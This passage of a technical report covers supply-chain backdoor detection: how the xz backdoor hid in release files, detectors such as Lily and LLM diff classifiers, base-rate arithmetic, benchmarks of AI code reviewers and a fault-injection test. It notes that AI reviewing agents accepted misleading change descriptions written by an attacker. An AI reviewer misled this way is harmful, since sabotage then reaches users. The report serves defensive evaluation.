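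Malka admits in a footnote that his check would not have found the backdoor in NixOS as shipped, because the method finds only changes that affect the finished program on the system doing the build. That is arguably enough for NixOS users, since their library was clean. Debian would have benefited more because its package builds met the attacker's conditions. A distribution that adopts the method should run both builds with its real packaging commands.

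The method also requires reproducible builds. Malka rebuilt the basic tools from 17 NixOS versions published between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible in all of them. In 12 versions, one or two other packages were not reproducible. These tended to be the same ones, such as the compiler GCC until 2021, so a distribution could leave the known exceptions out of the check.

The suspect xz is already part of the system when the second build starts, so it could in principle interfere with that build and make the results match. Malka considers such an attack extremely complex and accepts the risk.

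### Why regenerating configure was not enough

If the danger lies in generated files, an obvious remedy is to regenerate them. According to Bunk, Debian's package build regenerated the Autoconf files for the backdoored versions of xz.

The new `configure` script still contained the attacker's commands because the attacker had altered one of the macro files that Autoconf uses to build it. Regenerating `configure` removes changes to the script itself but carries over any changes to its input files.

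The version number of 30 may have mattered because GNU's tools use these numbers to choose between two copies of a macro file. They would have treated the altered copy as newer than a genuine one on the build machine. A reviewer should therefore delete every file that exists only in the archive before regenerating anything. The tools then have to supply their own copies, so the result is much the same as building from the repository.

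### Would the attacker have committed the file?

In April 2024, participants on the Reproducible Builds mailing list discussed how much it would help to build from Git. In *New supply-chain security tool*, kpcyrd (2024) introduced backseat-signed, a program that checks whether a snapshot of a Git repository is the source that Arch Linux or Debian used for a package. kpcyrd wanted distributions to build from such snapshots instead of archives with 25,000 lines of generated shell script. Arch Linux already did so for many packages and switched some more after the xz backdoor.

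Bunk instead wanted an automatic and completely reliable check that a signed archive matches a signed tag in the project's repository. kpcyrd replied that signatures are overrated, and that knowing what code goes into a program matters more than knowing who supplied it.

Bunk then objected that nearly all of the xz backdoor was already in the repository, and that the attacker could have put the small remaining part there too. He called a security tool that makes no difference in this case "snake oil", and argued that nobody can realistically defend against a project's own maintainer. On Debian's list, Vincent Bernat also thought that the attacker would have committed the file. Someone replied that more developers now build and test from Git than from release archives, so a backdoor in Git would reach more people who might notice it.

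kpcyrd would count it as a win if the next attacker had to commit a backdoor where everybody can see it. Bunk responded by attaching the altered macro file to his message and asking whether kpcyrd could find the malicious part without help.

Bunk's challenge is fair, and the stray dot in xz's Landlock test supports him, since it went unnoticed in a public diff for a month. But the macro file would still have been easier to check if it had been committed. It would have had an author, a date and a message, and a reviewer or a script could have compared it with GNU's copy as soon as it appeared. Jia Tan kept the file out of the repository although committing it would have been easier, which suggests that the attacker saw some risk in doing so. Building from Git doesn't replace review, but without it, a review of the commits may not apply to what users install.

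### The new release against the previous one

Kekäläinen makes this comparison without a repository, using diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two archives and reports the differences inside them, even for many binary formats. He suggests saving the report as text and asking a language model to list suspicious changes. This is one of the few ways to get the archive's extra files, which no commit contained, into a reviewer model's context.

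Comparing xz 5.6.0 with the previous release would have shown the full text of the altered macro file and the new fixtures, but also every legitimate change between the two. Comparing 5.6.1 with 5.6.0 would have been more useful, because less had changed and the altered fixtures would have stood out. Releases of larger projects can differ by millions of lines, so several groups have built tools that search the differences automatically.

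### Lily: comparing what two versions do

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, which compares how two versions of a program behave. Lily fuzzes the new version and records which system calls each generated input causes. System calls are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program.

Lily raises an alarm only if an input meets two conditions. The new version must respond with a combination of system calls that it never makes on a set of ordinary test inputs from earlier fuzzing runs, and the old version must not make that combination on the same input. In the vsFTPd case, the fuzzer eventually produces a username containing `:)`. The backdoored version opens a network connection and starts a command shell, which no ordinary login does, while the previous version handles it like any other username. Lily then reports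 the changed lines responsible, which here are seven lines of a 1,407-line diff.

The researchers tested Lily on 13 programs, including PHP, SQLite and OpenSSL. Three of the backdoors were real, from PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and the researchers' group had made the other ten for an earlier benchmark. Each test used ten minutes of fuzzing, and they repeated it 20 times because fuzzing is partly random.

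| | Backdoored versions: runs with an alarm | Safe versions: runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single commits | 233 of 260 (90%) | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Whole releases | 828 of 1,000 (83%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Requiring behaviour to be both new and unusual greatly reduces false alarms. For safe releases, looking only for new behaviour gave false alarms in 58% of runs, and looking only for unusual behaviour gave them in 20%.

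Detection rates varied widely between programs. At the release level, Lily found the backdoor in every run for seven of the 13 programs, but in only 39% of runs for the image library libpng. The low scores came from older releases with immature *fuzzing harnesses*, the small programs that feed generated inputs to the code under test. Across 337 commits, fuzzing reached about 32% of the changed lines on average, and Lily would miss a backdoor in the rest.

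The paper's abstract states that Lily would have prevented real-world incidents, meaning the three real cases in the test set. xz isn't among the 13 programs, and the paper doesn't claim that Lily would have caught its backdoor. The paper cites the backdoor's cryptographic checks as an example of a technique that keeps a fuzzer from triggering hidden code. Lily would probably have missed the backdoor, since a fuzzer can't guess the attacker's key, and a harness that feeds compressed files to `liblzma` never starts `sshd`.

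### Language models that read the differences

Another approach examines compiled code without running it. In *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, by Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), a tool first lists the functions that were added, changed or removed between two compiled programs. A language model describes each of these functions and rates how sensitive its behaviour is, for example whether it opens network connections or reads passwords. The five or ten highest-scoring functions then go to a model that answers "malicious" or "benign".

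The best setup, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, found 64% of the malicious updates in a benchmark of 392 updates to six open-source programs. Of the updates it flagged as malicious, 98% were malicious.

The researchers also compared `liblzma` from the backdoored xz 5.6.0 with the clean version 5.4.7. The two differed in 79 functions, and both GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ranked functions from the backdoor among the five most sensitive. Their verdicts varied:

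| Model giving the verdict | Summaries by GPT-5 | Summaries by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | malicious | malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | malicious | benign |

The smaller model received the right functions but dismissed them when it relied on its own descriptions. GPT-5's summaries described the behaviour as "atypical for liblzma", which may have changed the smaller model's verdict. This is only one backdoor, and it is famous. Both models appeared more than a year after its discovery, so they may have learned from published analyses that `liblzma` once contained such code. Still, the method has an advantage here because it examines the library that users would run, however the payload got into it.

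Package registries are easier to monitor because most JavaScript and Python packages contain readable code. In March 2026, Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic built a monitor in one afternoon, which he describes in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (2026). It checks npm and PyPI for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages and downloads the old and new versions without installing them. A language model then classifies the differences as malicious or benign, and the monitor messages Desimone if they are classified as malicious.

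Three days later it flagged version 0.30.4 of axios, a very popular JavaScript package for web requests. Attackers had taken over a maintainer's npm account and published two bad versions. They had added a dependency named `plain-crypto-js`, whose `postinstall` script installed the malware, rather than putting the malware in axios itself. A new dependency with no obvious use is a small change, but much easier to spot than hidden machine code. Comparing the package with the axios repository would probably have revealed the dependency too, since the attackers published straight to npm.

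Before the monitor flagged the package, Elastic's own security software had already raised alerts on a computer that had installed it. The monitor identified the cause, which the people handling those alerts did not yet know.

Desimone saw no false alarms over the weekend. He had told the model to report only high-confidence cases and had based its instructions on a single earlier attack. He warns that the small sample could explain this result.

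### One bad release in 10,000

Lily gives a false alarm for 4.3% of safe releases. Whether that is low enough depends on how many releases are bad, which nobody knows. Suppose it is one in 10,000. Among 10,000 releases, Lily would raise about 0.043 × 9,999 ≈ 430 false alarms. It would have an 83% chance of catching the one bad release, which adds 0.83 true alarms on average. The chance that any particular alarm is real is then 0.83 / (430 + 0.83), or about one in 520.

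| Assumed share of bad releases | False alarms per 10,000 releases | True alarms per 10,000 releases | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 430 | 0.83 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 430 | 8.3 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 426 | 83 | 16% |

The 4.3% false alarm rate is unreliable. Of the 43 false alarms, 40 came from two releases of the sound library libsndfile, which Lily flagged in every run. Without libsndfile the rate is 0.33%, which gives about 33 false alarms for every 0.87 true ones. With only 50 safe releases in the test, one program can change the result tenfold.

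The same arithmetic applies to the other detectors. The benchmark by Udeshi and colleagues had three malicious updates for every clean one, so a tool that called everything malicious would have been right 75% of the time. Their 98% accuracy means about four false alarms among 98 clean updates. If one release in 10,000 were malicious, that false alarm rate would produce roughly 400 false alarms per 10,000 releases, against 0.64 true ones.

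Desimone doesn't say how many releases his monitor checked, but at two dozen an hour for three days, it would have been about 1,700. Even with no false alarms in 1,700 releases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%, which would still mean 17 false alarms for each bad release. That would be a very good result, but confirming it would take several months of data.

These numbers rule out automatically blocking releases based on Lily's findings alone. A distribution that did so would hold up 430 good releases for every bad one it stopped, and some of the 430 would contain urgent security fixes.

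Lily looks much better as a way to decide what a person reads. Its reports averaged at most 12 lines per program. If each takes ten minutes to check, the 430 false alarms from 10,000 releases would take about 72 hours, which a large distribution can manage. But a reader who has dismissed 400 alarms in a row may dismiss the next one out of habit. Delaying new releases by a few days, as Desimone also recommends, gives people time to check the alarms properly.

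Running the same detector again won't remove many false alarms, because the libsndfile releases would fail every time. It helps more to check whether the release archive contains a file that nobody can trace to the repository or to a known tool. If it does, the chance of tampering is already well above one in 10,000. If that chance is one in 100, about one in six of Lily's alarms would be real.

It therefore makes sense to run the exact comparisons first. For `postage`, a CI job and a second machine can each create the release archive independently from the approved tag. The team publishes the archive only if the two copies are identical, and keeps a reviewed list of every file in the archive that isn't in the repository. An unexpected file on that list stops the release until someone explains it, even if the detectors report nothing.

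## Adding the missing files to the review and measuring what it catches

In the audit of the 12-file `postage` change, the reviewer model never received four files that affect the running service. Adding them to its context would fill that gap but could make the review worse, because everything in the context competes for the model's attention. In at least one experiment, every model reviewed worse when it received more than the diff.

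### SWE-PRBench: lower scores with more context

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source repositories, with the comments human reviewers wrote on them. Eight models reviewed a sample of 100 pull requests, each with three amounts of context. The table gives the scores of three models.

| What the model received | Token budget | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | Mistral Large 3 |
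|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diff and a short summary of the change | 2,000 | 0.190 | 0.181 | 0.170 |
| The same, plus surrounding code | 2,200 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| The same, plus outlines of the tests | 2,500 | 0.122 | 0.118 | 0.135 |

Given only the diff, the models found 15–31% of the issues that people had raised, according to the paper's abstract, or 21–31% according to its results table. All eight scored lower with the fullest context than with the diff alone, although the scores of two Mistral models rose slightly at the last step.

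The share of issues found counts for 40% of the score, and the formula deducts points for false claims and repetition. The results table gives detection rates only for reviews of the diff alone, so some of the drop in score may come from more wrong comments rather than more missed issues.

The system also limited the diff to 1,200 tokens and four files. The median pull request touched six files, and a change with the median 158 added and 22 removed lines needs about 1,800 tokens at roughly ten tokens a line. Many reviews must therefore have started from an incomplete diff. The surrounding code came from the old version of each file. Kumar suspects that the models couldn't reliably tell changed lines from unchanged ones once both appeared in one long text.

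SWE-PRBench is a preprint by a single author, and its data leave out most of what this report covers. The selection excluded automated dependency updates and changes that touched only tests, and the 350 pull requests include one security fix. The paper also gives two incompatible breakdowns of its issue types. The share of pull requests with an issue visible in the changed lines is 34% in the text but 66% in the dataset table. The finding that context hurt most on issues that depend on surrounding code relies on the same classification, so it needs some caution.

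### AACR-Bench and the Go study

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews that use a fixed context with reviews by agents that fetch their own. Its test set has 200 pull requests in ten programming languages and 1,505 known issues. About a quarter of the issues came from the original human reviews. Language models proposed the rest, and experienced engineers checked them.

| Model | Issues found: no extra code | Issues found: agent | Correct comments: no extra code | Correct comments: agent |
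|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.9% | 10.1% | 8.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6% | 4.7% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 27.4% | 4.4% | 9.4% | 15.3% |

This benchmark, which people sometimes cite in favour of agents, only partly supports them in Claude's case. As an agent, Claude made far fewer comments and a much larger share of them were correct, but it missed most of what it had found without tools. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose slightly for Claude and fell for the other four models.

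Differences in the instructions may explain much of this. The agents were told not to report anything they weren't certain of, and to ignore general security issues unless the project's own rules required otherwise. The other runs were prompted to report defects and security problems of every kind. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using an agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding three pieces of code found by search. They describe a sharp drop for Claude with keyword search, but their main table seems to list that method's rows under the wrong models, since the rows contradict the paper's breakdown by issue type. With the rows reassigned to match that breakdown, neither keyword search nor embeddings changed any model's F1 by more than one percentage point.

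Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) found a benefit in a study of Go code, *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*. They had DeepSeek-V3 review 1,438 pieces of changed code, each at most 20 lines long, and a second model edited the code according to each comment. A review succeeded if any of its comments led to exactly the edit that the developers had made after the human review. The human comments succeeded only 36.1% of the time, which is a practical ceiling for the model's reviews.

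| Context | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The changed lines only | 21.8% |
| Plus random code from the same commit | 23.0% |
| Plus the enclosing function and similar code from the same commit | 25.6% |
| The same, plus definitions and uses of the names in the change | 24.9% |
| Comments from the best context and from the changed lines only, merged | 28.0% |

The third kind of context slightly reduced the benefit of the other two. In one case the model had noticed that a function call used `"http"` instead of `"tls"`, but it stopped reporting the mistake when it received more code. Merging recovers some of these losses, but part of the last gain comes from running the model twice, since two runs on the changed lines alone would have reached about 24.5%.

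### Why the results differ

The three studies score reviews differently. The Go study does not penalise wrong comments, and the model made about four comments with the best context, compared with three without. Kumar deducts points for false claims. Context that leads a model to make more comments, some right and some wrong, could raise its score in the Go study and lower it in Kumar's.

The benefit of added context also depends on how many comments the model may make. The same context gained 3.8 percentage points when Sun and colleagues let the model list every issue, but 1.2 when they asked for only the most important one. Extra code seems to change which problem the model ranks first, and only a list has room for both the old problem and the new one.

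The studies also selected context differently. The Go study added the whole function around a change of a few lines, which is about as relevant as context can be, while SWE-PRBench packed shortened extracts around a shortened diff. But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because even random code helped a little in the Go study.

More importantly for hidden files, all three studies added *unchanged* code to a diff. Their results are a reason not to paste in every settings file, build script and lockfile in the repository just in case, but they don't justify letting a filter rule hide a two-line edit to `settings.ini` from the reviewer, since that edit is part of the change itself.

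### Newer results and a missing test

Agents have improved a lot since those studies. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built CRBugBench from 1,000 bugs in open-source projects and 800 from one company, all of which people had found and fixed. The agent could explore the whole repository but wasn't told that the change contained a bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the open-source bugs within its top five comments, for about $2.97 a review. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, found 47.7%.

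These runs had no diff-only version for comparison, so they don't show how much the exploring contributed. The odds of catching a bug were about 2.6 times higher if the bug was visible in the diff, after adjusting for size and other differences. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's own code, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff. Changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and settings, were also harder to review.

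An agent with tools may still not look for the files it needs. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) found that coding agents rarely search for security-relevant code. The paper tested models on writing code rather than reviewing it, but a reviewer model may have the same weakness.

No published test appears to score reviewer models separately on changes to build scripts, configuration and CI definitions. CRBugBench discarded review comments on non-source files when it collected bugs found before merging, and it warns that results may differ for configuration-heavy code. AACR-Bench has 19 pull requests about tests or CI but no separate score for them. In the Ciri experiments described earlier, models judged whether a configuration file contained a mistake, which is only part of reviewing a change.

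The closest test concerns instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, gave three reviewing agents the full repository and compared their comments with 1,962 concerns from past reviews. The agents recovered 1.3–3.9% of the concerns. This range is not comparable with the 71.9%, which measures something different. Many of the concerns were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule was necessary or out of date, and agents got no credit for raising valid problems that no reviewer had mentioned. The result is a poor guide to how often an agent would notice a wrong value in `settings.ini`, but it does suggest that access to the repository is not enough.

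### Four ways to supply what is missing

**Showing the whole file** is the simplest design. For the `postage` change, the 66 lines from `settings.ini`, `rates.csv` and `jest.config.js` take up perhaps 700 tokens, but including the lockfile would make them hard to find. The model should also be shown which lines were edited. Even then, an environment variable may override a value in `settings.ini`, and the design doesn't suit binary fixtures or files that contain passwords.

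**A computed summary** replaces the files with the facts that a reviewer would otherwise have to work out. A script runs before the review and adds a few lines to the model's context:

```text
new_rates         production: on   (deploy/production.env overrides settings.ini)
fuel_surcharge    production: 0    (default; staging has 60)
HAVE_ZLIB         before: yes      after: no
tests/parcel.bin  opened by: make check only
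```

The first two lines come from tracing flags, the third from comparing build settings, and the last from recording which files each step opens. Somebody has to write and maintain the script, and a change to the build requires two builds before the review can start. The script should come from the main branch and run on a disposable machine, because otherwise the author of a change could edit its summary.

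A summary can be wrong in ways a reviewer is unlikely to notice. If the script doesn't account for the flag service, it reports the default without any warning that the real value may differ. It should therefore print "unknown" for anything it couldn't resolve. The evidence for this design is indirect. CRBugBench suggests that models do better with problems that are visible in their input, but this is a correlation. For Go and TypeScript projects, Kumar's larger contexts included a similar map from environment variables to the code that uses them, but the paper doesn't score the map separately.

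**A separate reviewer** is a second model run that receives only the build, configuration and CI changes, with instructions written for them. This keeps a 600-line test file from crowding out a one-line setting. It needs at least one more run, and adding agents isn't always better value. Yang and colleagues report that multi-agent review gained 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while prompting one agent to explore more gained 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost. However, they divided up the same review and didn't try a specialist for build files.

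The specialist can miss mistakes that span the two reviews. It sees `new_rates` change to `on`, but the mistake is in `refund.c`, which belongs to the other reviewer, so it also needs the source diff, or at least tools to search for the flag. It may also report more findings than most teams would keep reading. In *LLM-Driven CI/CD Workflow Intelligence for Cyber Systems Engineering*, Shen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model pipeline on 75,201 CI workflows and got 434,769 findings, nearly six per workflow, mostly about reliability and maintainability.

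**A required human owner** works even if the model receives none of these files. The main drawback is that changes have to wait for approval. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) found that about 7% of workflow files change in a given week, so a company with 500 of them should expect around 35 changed files a week, before counting settings and build scripts. The added work would be minor for a small project.

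The owner may approve a change without reading it. Yang, He and Zhou found that over 70% of the 2,870 instruction-file changes they studied received no substantive review. In 69% of cases, the edit was part of a larger pull request, where it is easy to overlook. Those projects may not have required an owner's approval, but requiring it doesn't guarantee a careful review. Owners need the computed summary as much as the model does.

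| Design | Main cost | Typical failure | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | Tokens | The important line gets lost, or an override cancels it | Short files that people write by hand |
| Computed summary | Writing the script, extra builds | The script omits something and nobody notices | Flags, macros, fixtures |
| Separate reviewer | At least one more model run | It misses links to the source code, or comments too much | Large mixed changes |
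| Human owner | Delay and staff time | Approval without reading | CI definitions, secrets, money |

Most teams will want to combine these approaches. For `postage`, a sensible start is to restore the small files to the diff, add the summary, and require an owner for anything that runs automatically. If the budget allows two runs, the Go study supports doing one without the extra context and merging the comments from both.

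### A test with inserted faults

No published figure covers these files, so a team has to measure its own reviewer. It can put known, harmless faults into a test repository and count how many the reviewer reports. Each fault needs a counterpart in the source code with the same effect. If the reviewer catches only a third of the faults in settings files, its catch rate on the counterparts shows whether the settings files are the problem or the reviewer is weak in general.

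| File | Inserted fault | Equal fault in source code |
|---|---|---|
| `settings.ini` | `fuel_surcharge` changes from 60 to 6 | `price.c` divides the surcharge by ten |
| `rates.csv` | One price changes from 420 to 42 cents | `price.c` returns 42 for that weight |
| `Makefile` | The build defines `TEST`, so the service prints a test message | `price.c` prints the message in every build |
| `configure.ac` | A new default leaves out request logging | The logging function returns before it writes anything |
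| CI definition | The job ignores a failed test | The test program always reports success |
| `tests/parcel.bin` | The recorded parcel weighs 50 grams instead of 500 | The same weight changes in `test_price.c` |

The procedure has six steps:

1. Copy the project into a private test repository that has no keys and can't deploy anything. Copy the review settings too, including the filter rules and any exclusions that administrators have set, or the test will measure a different reviewer.
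2. Take ordinary changes from the project's history. Make three versions of each: one as it was, one with a fault in a non-source file, and one with the equal fault in source code.
3. Build and run each version to confirm that the fault does what it should. A fault that has no effect is not a miss when the reviewer ignores it.
4. Submit the versions in random order, each in a fresh copy, so that the reviewer can't find the other two. Keep the original title and description, and don't tell the reviewer about the test.
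5. Decide in advance what counts as a catch. A reasonable rule is that the comment must identify the file or setting and describe what will go wrong. "Please double-check the configuration" doesn't count. The person who scores the comments shouldn't know which design produced them.
6. For each miss, find out whether the model had received the file, from the logs or with the made-up test words from the coverage audit.

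Suppose the team prepares 30 changes, and the reviewer catches 24 of the 30 source faults but only 9 of the 30 faults in other files. Of the 21 faults it misses there, 15 are in files it never received and 6 are in files it read. Removing the filter rules can fix at most the first 15. The other 6 need a better summary, a different reviewer or a person. If the reviewer also flags the configuration in 20 of the 30 unaltered versions, some of its 9 catches were probably luck.

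The team can now add the computed summary and run the same faults again. Suppose catches rise from 9 to 18, with 10 faults newly caught and 1 lost. The 19 faults with the same result both times are not evidence for either design. If the summary made no difference, each of the other 11 would be equally likely to be newly caught or lost, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would be 2 × (1 + 11) / 2<sup>11</sup>, or about 1.2%. This is the exact McNemar test, which Sun and colleagues also used to compare their contexts.

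One round takes 90 reviews, 30 of each version. At $2.97 per review, which CRBugBench reports for its best model, a round costs about $270, and the staff time to prepare 60 believable faults will cost far more. The faults can be reused, so repeating the test after the vendor changes its product is much cheaper. Past attacks such as xz make poor test cases because a model may recognise them from its training data.

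### What 30 trials can show

Suppose the improved reviewer catches all 30 faults. This doesn't mean that it misses nothing. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of 30 catches in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. The largest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095

A reviewer that misses almost one fault in ten could therefore pass this test with a perfect score. The *rule of three*, an approximation, divides three by the number of trials, which here gives 10%.

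| Misses | Trials | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45% |
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 14.9% |
| 3 | 30 | 23.9% |
| 0 | 59 | 5% |
| 0 | 299 | 1% |

The first row matters because 30 faults spread evenly over six file types leave only five for each. A reviewer that catches all five faults in CI definitions could still miss nearly half of all such faults. A team that wants a figure for CI definitions needs at least 30 faults in them, and testing two important file types properly is probably better than testing six badly.

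The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the faults the team cares about. Running one fault 30 times shows only how consistently the reviewer handles that fault, and 30 small variations on a wrong surcharge are not much better. The most useful faults are configuration mistakes from the project's history, supplemented by ones a colleague invents without knowing how the reviewer works.

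These percentages don't apply to a deliberate attacker, because they estimate how often the reviewer misses a fault drawn from a certain collection, and an attacker chooses the fault. If the reviewer misses 5% of faults because it never interprets one kind of build script correctly, someone who knows this can succeed almost every time. An attacker can also write the description of the change, and Yang and colleagues found cases in which agents accepted a misleading one. A good result on inserted faults is a reason to rely on the reviewer to catch honest mistakes, but protection against sabotage has to come from limits that hold even when the reviewer is fooled, such as an owner's approval and a build step that can't open the test files.
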